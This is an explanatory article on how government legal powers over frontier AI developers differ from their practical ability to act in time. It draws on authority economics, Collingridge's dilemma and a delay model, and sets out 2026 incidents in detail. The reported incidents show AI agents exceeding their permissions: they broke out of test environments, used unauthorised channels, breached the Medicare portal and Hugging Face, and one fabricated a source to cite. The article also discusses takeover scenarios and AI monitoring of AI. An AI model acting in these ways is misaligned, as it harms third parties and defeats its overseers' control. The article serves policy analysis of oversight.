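# Nominal and effective government leverage over frontier AI developers

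## What nominal and effective leverage mean, and when each runs out

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Since 2025 several governments have gained legal powers over such companies. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, California's governor signed a law on frontier models that September, and New York's governor signed another in December. These laws require developers to document how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents.

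A legal power helps only if officials learn of a problem, understand it and act in time to change the outcome. Much of what they would need to know about happens inside the companies, before the public sees anything.

### Internal deployment and information asymmetry

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without releasing it to outsiders. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or generate training data for its successor. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and a growing number never to be released. They argue that AI that speeds up a developer's own research gives it a compounding commercial lead, and that a developer with such a lead may prefer not to show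 competitors its best system.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems available only to the developer, as do Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead include any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. They worry that the narrower definition stops covering a model on the day of its release, although its sensitive work inside the company continues. That is a good reason to use the wider definition in disclosure rules. The narrower one is more useful for questions of timing, because outsiders see least before release.

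Models used internally also tend to run with fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permissions that no customer receives: reading the company's private code, writing experimental code and launching training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user complaints, research, journalism and competitors' analysis. Internal use produces none of this evidence, so officials depend on what the company chooses or is required to tell them. Kwon and Casper compare this with other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site at reactors with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing begins.

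The result is an information asymmetry, in which the developer knows things about its models and their use that the government does not. Kwon and Casper argue that the problem is circular, since oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let regulators demand a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But regulators would first have to know which company to investigate, and they would have no reason to ask about a system used only inside the company that built it.

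The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, says the information asymmetry exists partly because much of the relevant information is proprietary and developers are slow to share it for commercial reasons. The experts add that developers cannot always predict their own models' behaviour. Even a government with complete access to a developer's files would therefore face the same uncertainty.

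Governments and developers can narrow the gap in several ways. A reporting mandate is a legal duty to tell a government about models, risks or incidents. California, for example, requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. In pre-release testing, a government body or other outsider tests a model before the developer releases it. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

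### Two kinds of leverage and two points of no return

Nominal leverage is what a government has the legal power to make a developer do. Effective leverage is what the government can bring about in time, given its information, staff and speed. Suppose a minister can legally order any model offline but learns about a dangerous one from a newspaper, a month after it caused damage. Her nominal leverage is large, but she has no effective leverage over that model. Effective leverage can also exceed nominal leverage, because a developer may comply with a request that no law backs.

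Nominal and effective leverage run out on different days. Nominal leverage runs out at the legal point of no return, the last day on which a lawful order could be given and still take effect in time to change the outcome. Effective leverage runs out at the effective point of no return, the last day on which a warning sign inside a developer could still lead to government action in time. The effective point comes first because officials need time to get from a warning sign to an order.

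The outcome in question is one that nobody can undo, such as the theft of a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues give subtler cases, in which a misaligned or compromised model working on AI research plants exploitable flaws in code or corrupts the training data of later models.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

Economists had already studied this kind of gap inside firms. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control the board and the board formally controls the managers, but managers often approve whatever their divisions propose. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that officials can hold substantial control over a bureaucracy they do not own. Aghion and Tirole built a model of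 it in which real authority depends on who has the relevant information.

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works under her. They face at least three possible projects, which initially look the same to both of them. Each puts effort into finding out what the projects would bring. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. A party that fails learns nothing.

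If the principal knows the projects, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the agent thinks. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because she knows of nothing better and his favourite is, on average, worth something to her. If neither knows them, nobody proposes anything, because at least one project is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. So in practice the principal decides with probability E, the agent decides with probability (1 − E)e, and no project goes ahead with probability (1 − E)(1 − e).

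In this example, which uses invented figures, a government is the principal and a developer is the agent. The government learns what it needs to know in 10% of cases and the developer in 90%. The government then decides 10% of cases, the developer decides 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and in the remaining 9% nobody proposes anything, although the government formally has the last word in every case. If the government learned what it needed in 20% of cases, the developer's share would fall to 72%. A less competent developer would not help the government. If the developer knew only half the time, its share would drop to 45%, but the government would still decide 10%, and nothing would happen in the other 45%.

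How much this matters depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, α, which is the fraction of her best possible payoff, B, that the principal can expect when the agent's preferred option goes ahead. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, or 0.10B + 0.81αB with the figures above. If α is 0.9, the government still gets about 83% of its best possible payoff. If α is 0.2, it gets about 26%. Two people who agree on every fact about information asymmetry can therefore disagree about whether it is a problem, if only one of them thinks developers want roughly what the public wants.

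Aghion and Tirole also ask when the agent would help the principal to learn. In an extension of their model, the agent can share or withhold information that would make the principal's inquiries easier. If she becomes informed, she chooses her favourite project, which gives him a fraction β of his own best payoff. If she stays ignorant, he gets his full payoff whenever he is informed, which happens with probability e. He therefore gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, the developer would volunteer information only if the government's preferred choice left it with more than 90% of what its own choice would bring. A developer could thus withhold information without any malice, which is a fair argument for making reports compulsory.

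Other results are relevant to governments with few technical staff. A principal who supervises many agents learns less about each and has less control over them. A principal who must decide quickly investigates less and is more likely to approve what the agent proposes. When several superiors with different aims share authority, the agent can sometimes play them off against one another, although the chance that one of them will veto his proposal may also rise. Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the agent needs no prior approval but the principal may stop a project later at some cost. She therefore steps in only when the loss she discovers exceeds that cost. A government is in a similar position if it requires no licence for training or using a model but may order the developer to withdraw it.

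The fit is imperfect, partly because a state does not hire a frontier developer, although the two economists do list a supranational authority and a country among their examples. They also treat the agent's effort as something the principal wants and can stifle by supervising too closely. But where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax fraud, they accept that closer monitoring improves behaviour. AI oversight involves both situations. Hiding an incident resembles embezzlement, while choosing a training method for an untried kind of model looks more like choosing among unknown projects.

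A more important limit is that an uninformed principal in this model always approves the agent's proposal only because, by assumption, she weakly prefers it to no project. She can always choose no project, which has a known payoff of zero. A government that expects serious harm can do so every time, without inside knowledge. The June 2026 order by which the US government took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline is an example of a blanket ban.

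In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a more selective use of the same power. Suppose one of the projects would seriously harm the principal, and the agent has evidence about it that she can check. She can then refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. A licensing rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer works the same way. A government that lacks information therefore keeps its formal authority but can use it less precisely. A ban stops useful work along with dangerous work, and the power to impose one does not help a government judge when preventing the harm is worth losing the useful work.

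### Collingridge's dilemma

Aghion and Tirole's principal knows less than somebody else does, but early in a technology's life nobody may know enough. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could control it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

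Croy (1996) explains the reasoning behind this in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, somebody must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and somebody must be able to change it. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design or use, but no one could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. Decades later everyone could see the smog, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them as well.

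Collingridge thought better prediction was a hopeless remedy. He advised keeping options open and choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Croy objects that this advice needs the very foresight Collingridge rules out. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody must decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy thinks that with most technologies people are neither totally ignorant nor informed only when it is too late, and can make predictions of varying reliability. The sensible amount of monitoring therefore depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which a government also has to find out.

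The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but that regulators have often managed it. Sometimes the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the risks were hard to calculate, but a small number of competent operators could build in layers of protection from the start. In many of these successes, regulation lagged behind the harm and then caught up, which works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime, an important caveat for AI. The article lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the cases that have gone badly, and that description fits general-purpose AI fairly well.

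The same article divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Nominal leverage is only legal authority, and a government can have a lot of it but little of the other three.

The International AI Safety Report describes a current version of Collingridge's problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Carmakers in 1908 had no data on urban smog, but a frontier developer may well have logs of its model misbehaving in the first week of internal use. Some of the early knowledge that Collingridge thought unobtainable may therefore exist, though only the developer has it. Reporting mandates and embedded assessors can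 get this knowledge to officials earlier, but they cannot help with harms that the developer has not noticed either.

### Losing the ability to act before the harm arrives

In Collingridge's late stage, control becomes increasingly difficult and expensive. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, described a late stage in which no amount of effort or money would be enough. His essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* addresses people who plan their careers around forecasts of when AI might take over the world. It argues that the date that should matter to them is the day they lose the ability to significantly change the course of events, which might come years before any AI holds political power.

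He gave three scenarios. In the first, a developer has a superhuman system still in confinement, nobody knows how to align it with human aims, and rivals are about to build and release their own. Too little time remains to persuade them of the danger, so the outcome is already settled, even though the conquest might take years. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, persuasive AI tools degrade public debate until neither companies nor governments will take the risk seriously.

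These cases are imagined, and Kokotajlo offers no data on how likely they are. His reasoning does not depend on them, or on AI. It applies to any harm whose effects lag far behind its causes, where the time that matters is when someone can still act. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about existential risk in general, with climate change as the example.

Kokotajlo's point of no return needs narrowing for governments because it applies to everyone trying to reduce AI risk and covers every means they have, including research and persuasion. A government's point of no return depends on its own powers and how it gets information, so two governments facing the same developer may reach theirs months apart. Stix and colleagues similarly warn that the window for policy intervention on internal deployment may close soon, since they expect commercial incentives to lead developers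 to keep more systems in-house.

### The delay model

Simple arithmetic makes the two points of no return comparable. Let T be the day on which a harm becomes irreversible. Between the first warning sign inside a developer and an order that takes effect, officials must get through four delays:

- learn: the time from the sign's appearance until an official hears of it;
- understand: the time that staff need to work out whether the sign is real and how serious it is;
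- decide: the time for choosing a response, clearing it with lawyers and superiors, and issuing it;
- enforce: the time until the developer has actually complied.

The effective point of no return is T − (learn + understand + decide + enforce), the latest a warning sign can appear and still lead to timely action. The legal point of no return is T − enforce, because an order given any later would take effect too late.

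The following numbers are hypothetical. A developer starts using a model internally on day 0, and the harm becomes irreversible on day 120. Enforcement takes 5 days, so the legal point of no return is day 115. One government relies on quarterly reports. At worst, the sign appears just after a report is filed, and officials wait 90 days for the next one. They then need 30 days to understand it and 10 to decide. Another government has an assessor embedded in the company, who hears of the sign within 5 days. Because the assessor already knows the systems and can question the staff, understanding the sign takes 10 days, and the decision again takes 10.

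| | Quarterly reports, worst case | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | 90 days | 5 days |
| Understand | 30 days | 10 days |
| Decide | 10 days | 10 days |
| Enforce | 5 days | 5 days |
| Total delay | 135 days | 30 days |
| Legal point of no return | day 115 | day 115 |
| Effective point of no return | day −15 | day 90 |

Both governments could lawfully stop the model until day 115. The government with the embedded assessor could act on any sign that appeared up to day 90. For the government with quarterly reports, the last day a sign could appear and still be acted on fell 15 days before anyone had used the model, so only a sign from training or early testing could have reached its officials in time.

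The quarterly figure is a worst case, and the actual figure depends heavily on when reports arrive. Officials who need 45 days after a report to understand, decide and enforce must have it by day 75. If a report arrives on day 75, every sign up to that day counts, but if it arrives on day 76, it is too late, and the last useful report came two weeks before first use. If a government depends on fixed reporting dates, its window therefore depends on luck. Even the worst case may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the report mentions the sign. Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries California requires need not include the underlying evaluation data, and that the state has no mechanism for checking them independently.

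The arithmetic also helps in choosing between reforms. Suppose the legislature gives the quarterly-report government a stronger enforcement power, and compliance now takes 1 day instead of 5. The legal point moves to day 119 and the effective point to day −11, still before first use. Suppose instead that the legislature leaves enforcement unchanged but requires developers to report a warning sign within 15 days. The total delay falls to 60 days and the effective point moves to day 60. In this example, earlier notice moves the effective point 75 days later, compared with four days for the stronger enforcement power.

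A blanket ban can be analyzed the same way. It needs no warning sign, so the learning and understanding delays disappear, and the government has until day 105 to begin a decision that takes 10 days to make and 5 to enforce. But the government gets this later deadline only by acting without evidence about the particular model, which brings back the evidence dilemma.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

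The example fixes T at day 120, but no official will ever have such a number. The developer may not have it either, since it cannot always predict what its models will do and may not recognise the step that made a harm irreversible. Even when T is known only as a range, a faster government is more likely to act in time. Suppose a sign appears on day 40 and T is equally likely to fall on any day from 60 to 180. With the embedded assessor, the government needs 30 days, so it acts in time if T is day 70 or later, a chance of about nine in ten. With quarterly reports, it needs 135 days in the worst case and acts in time only if T is day 175 or later, a chance of about one in twenty.

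There may be no single day when leverage runs out. Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. Each month of delay would then reduce what a government could still achieve. The model also assumes that a warning sign appears and that somebody recognises it. A harm with no warning sign, or whose only sign looks like an ordinary software fault, has no effective point of no return, because no speed of response would have helped.

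In practice, the delays can overlap or grow. Officials can shorten the total by drafting an order while the technical staff are still working out what happened. The total grows if officials disagree, wait for another agency or lose the one engineer who understood the system. The time needed for understanding and deciding is the hardest to estimate in advance and probably varies most from case to case.

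The legal point of no return can come earlier than the formula gives. If a court suspends an order for 30 days while it hears the developer's challenge, enforcement in the example takes 35 days instead of 5. The legal point then moves from day 115 to day 85, and the effective point with an embedded assessor moves from day 90 to day 60. If the legislature repeals the power on day 50, no order after that day is lawful. A sign must then appear by day 25 for a government with an embedded assessor to learn of it, understand it and issue an order in time.

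## AI incidents inside developers in 2026 and when governments learned of them

In 2026, AI agents from three frontier developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, entered other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Most of these agents were running in the developers' own tests and training, where outsiders could not watch them. As far as is publicly known, no government discovered any of the incidents itself. The dates when each party found out give real values for the first delay in the delay model, the time until an official hears of a warning sign.

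### The scale of work before release

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic compiled these figures itself and used its own models to rate the work, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact level. Still, a rise this large would be evident even with fairly large rating errors.

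The compounding lead that Stix and colleagues described in April 2025 depends on developers using their own models internally, with each better model taking over more of the research, so that each round may go faster than the last. Anthropic's figures are consistent with models taking on research but do not establish that progress speeds up as a result. The quarter of the work that Claude leads may be the easier part, and experiments may still have to wait for computing power however quickly a model designs them.

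OpenAI's search through its own records suggests how much activity a developer can accumulate without examining it closely. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI went back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. By October the company was using AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) on around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. These figures also come from OpenAI. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told US senators in September that agents now do so much so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and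 that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

Internal use also reveals faults that earlier tests miss. IT Brief New Zealand described an unreleased OpenAI model that had worked on long, open-ended tasks, including mathematics that OpenAI said led to the disproof of a well-known conjecture. During a limited internal rollout, the model took actions that its users had not authorised. OpenAI halted access, wrote new tests based on the failures, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored the model with restrictions. By this account the company responded sensibly, but its own staff noticed the problem, judged how serious it was and decided when to restore access.

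### What happened, and when each party found out

The earliest dated case is Anthropic's. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, with the first breach in April, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. In May a Google Gemini model also gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and this became public in September. The evidence for the details of the Gemini test is thin. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report on a different incident, mentions the test in its final paragraph and calls it the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test for real systems. That description is doubtful because Anthropic dates its first breach to April.

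The Medicare case is the most fully documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme, and its statistics portal gives researchers aggregate figures. In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. A company spokesperson said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

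OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, but the government did not formally hear of the breach until a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. At 2.42 am on 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

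Some accounts count 84 days from the incident to the notice because they use the US date for the incident, 18 June. In a single time zone the gap is 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it.

The Hugging Face breach was much larger. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share models and code. In July OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through channels they had no permission to use, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. By OpenAI's account, the main driver was an internal-only research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the evaluation, of which about 700 joined the attack.

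The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI gave further details at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

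Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki site, in events that closely resembled the run-up to the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about the swarm for weeks.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites. The agents had read publicly available information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to non-public information there. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) also reported that Transluce, an independent AI research lab, had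 found agents, apparently from OpenAI, that tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. Transluce found further activity aimed at other federal agencies and at sites in five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

The table gives the dates, in order of event where the event has one. Days in brackets count from the event.

| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Government told | Public learned |
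|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | No public date | No public date | 30 July (3 to 4 months after the first) |
| Three companies (Google) | May | No public date | No public date | September (3 to 5 months) |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July (7 days after the end) | No public date | 16 July, from Hugging Face (3 days after the end) |
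| German wiki (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026, no exact date | No public date | No public date | Early September, from Reuters |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | No public date | No public date | No public date | 25 September |

Of the six incidents, only the Medicare case has a public date for notice to a government, so it is the only one for which researchers can calculate the full delay. It may be unusual, since its details are known only because a senator asked for the documents.

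### What governments did once they knew

Services Australia did not open OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. Its cybersecurity team found the message in a daily sweep of the inbox on Friday 11 September and began checking the claim properly on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The shutdown came a little over five and a half days after OpenAI sent the email.

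The rest of the government learned of the incident more slowly. Services Australia rated it as low impact, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September described it as having no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. A member of the minister's staff had asked the agency that afternoon whether it had involved the institute. It had not, because it had concentrated on verifying and fixing the fault. That was a reasonable priority for a security team, but it meant that the government's specialists in model behaviour were among the last officials to learn of the incident.

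Soon after the case became public, the government formed a taskforce and began a forensic investigation, and Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. Kwon said the company should have told the affected parties much sooner. He said it had waited to learn more of the facts but had since concluded that partial information was better than none. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Anthropic told the committee that it knew of no such incident involving Australian government websites.

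On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but it did not publish the review's findings or the full report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (actions that the people in charge of a model did not intend). Another is to explore a criminal offence for a company that develops a model which does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Ministers also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties on developers that do not notify the government rapidly or allow independent checks of their models.

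EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that Australia's published AI review creates no new reporting duty and sets no start date, and that the government intends to introduce its legislation only in 2027. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find capable people to do the testing and investigating.

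OpenAI faces no penalty for the breach itself. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

In the United States, senators were the first to ask formal questions about the Hugging Face breach. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, first reported the investigation on 10 September, 56 days after Hugging Face's announcement. Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless that the company had continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Other senators also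 sent questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

Hawley then chaired a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, where Painter testified. Painter asked both government and companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what incidents occur. The senators differed over remedies. Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, dismissed the companies' voluntary safety pledge to the White House because they could stop honouring it. The hearing closed without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

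Hawley has outlined a bill that would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly and users liable for agents they deploy recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes but do not build reasonable safeguards. At the time, MeriTalk could not establish when he would introduce the bill (*Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). A liability law would work mainly by changing developers' incentives, since it would not give officials earlier notice of incidents.

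On the day of the hearing, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It may have begun for other reasons, and the public still doesn't know when the agency learned of any particular incident.

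### Who knew first

Hugging Face knew of the breach before OpenAI did, and before any regulator is known to have learned of it. Officials could have read about the breach in the news on 16 July, but they would have learned only that somebody had attacked Hugging Face. No public information connected the attack to OpenAI for the next four days, so even an official with full legal power over OpenAI would have had no reason to use that power.

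Other victims noticed nothing, including the government body in the Medicare case, which learned of the intrusion from the developer. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 6 October, but the company says a notice does not imply a security incident, so some may concern minor activity. The Department of Education said its reviews had found no sign of any impact on its website or databases, as one would expect if the attempted hack failed.

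A government that relied on victims for early warning would therefore miss many of the less conspicuous incidents. A technology company is likely to notice hundreds of agents attacking its infrastructure over several days, but a single agent that spends about an hour on an ageing statistics site and copies a few files may leave no traces that anyone checks.

The developer's own ignorance of the incident matters more for the design of a reporting mandate. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The other 57 days of the delay would have remained. The rule would have saved more time if OpenAI's security team found the incident before 12 August, but no deadline that starts with the company's knowledge could have produced a report in June.

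A different duty, to monitor agents as they work or soon afterwards, would address the 54 days before discovery. OpenAI had the records all along, but the search that found the incident was expensive and began only after the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reported that OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A company that misclassifies an event may honestly believe that it has nothing to report.

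One of the incidents OpenAI published in September suggests a similar lag. In October 2025, a model under test could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite that file as its source. OpenAI said it had observed all the published incidents in the previous six months. If both dates are right, the company noticed this one at least four months after it happened.

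In the German wiki case, by contrast, some staff knew of the incident, if the employees' account is accurate, but the company did not disclose it until Reuters did. A reporting mandate could have helped there if its deadline ran from when employees knew, not from when senior managers formally reached a conclusion. OpenAI similarly took 29 days after internally recording the Medicare breach to send its email.

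An earlier report could not have prevented the June Medicare intrusion, which was over within about an hour, but it might have served as a warning about later incidents. The Hugging Face attack began 22 days after the Medicare breach and also involved an OpenAI agent going around a barrier to finish its task. If OpenAI had spotted the first breach within a day or two and reported it, officials would have had about three weeks before the second.

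They probably would not have used them. Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact even in September, when rogue agents were already front-page news. Australia also had no regulator with authority over the tests that OpenAI was running in the United States. OpenAI probably had a better chance of preventing the July attack, since it could have tightened its evaluations if it had looked at its logs in June.

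### Disclosure without a specific law

OpenAI's defenders can point out that most of this information became public without any law on AI incidents requiring its disclosure. Whether California's reporting law covered the Hugging Face breach depends on how that law defines an incident. OpenAI told Services Australia about an intrusion that the agency would probably never have found. It also commissioned outside researchers, published a technical report, apologised to Australians on 29 September and sent a senior executive to answer questions in Sydney. Anthropic also disclosed its breaches itself. Both companies have since pledged to admit embedded assessors.

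OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with reports of six earlier incidents, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. News reports that Australian officials were reading at the time said that OpenAI would publish an incident within six business days once it was ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needed a minor investigation. If the company keeps to these limits, the public will hear of incidents faster than Services Australia did.

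A strict law could even reduce what companies disclose, because a developer that expects a penalty for each incident has a reason to search its logs less thoroughly and to let lawyers trim its reports. The Australian review recommended that the government explore protections for developers who report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching voluntarily, so it would be a mistake to punish such searches.

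The case for relying on goodwill has weaknesses, however. The wiki incident was confirmed only after a news agency had the story, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on US government sites on the day Transluce published its own findings. Transluce says it had already shown the company some of its evidence. Outside pressure therefore accounts for some of the disclosure, though nobody can say how much. The framework also leaves the main decision to the company, since researchers report an incident to senior safety leaders, who decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. According to the same article, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

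*أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report data breaches by their agents, and conceded that reporting is currently at their own discretion. A duty would also bind developers that are less willing to come forward. The public record now contains only the incidents that a company chose to disclose or that somebody outside happened to find, so it gives no reliable estimate of how many others there were.

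## Government testing bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States

Governments can test companies' AI models themselves instead of relying on the companies' own reports. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up a body to do this in 2023. The British body is the AI Security Institute. The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. It is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI.

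Neither the UK institute nor the US centre can order a developer to hand over a model. Both test with the developer's consent, so they have almost no nominal leverage. Their effective leverage depends on what their staff find and on whether the developer or someone in government acts on it.

### The US centre's money, leaders and reports

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) describes a very small organisation. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

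In July, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, had put the centre's funding for the year higher, at about $15 million. It gave the UK institute almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The two estimates are compatible because the centre has, besides its regular $10 million, a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, gives the UK institute's annual budget as about £66 million. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million, or 8.6 times the centre's regular funding and 5.7 times its funding with the loan. Mint's figure fits both of the other estimates, although all three may go back to the same official number.

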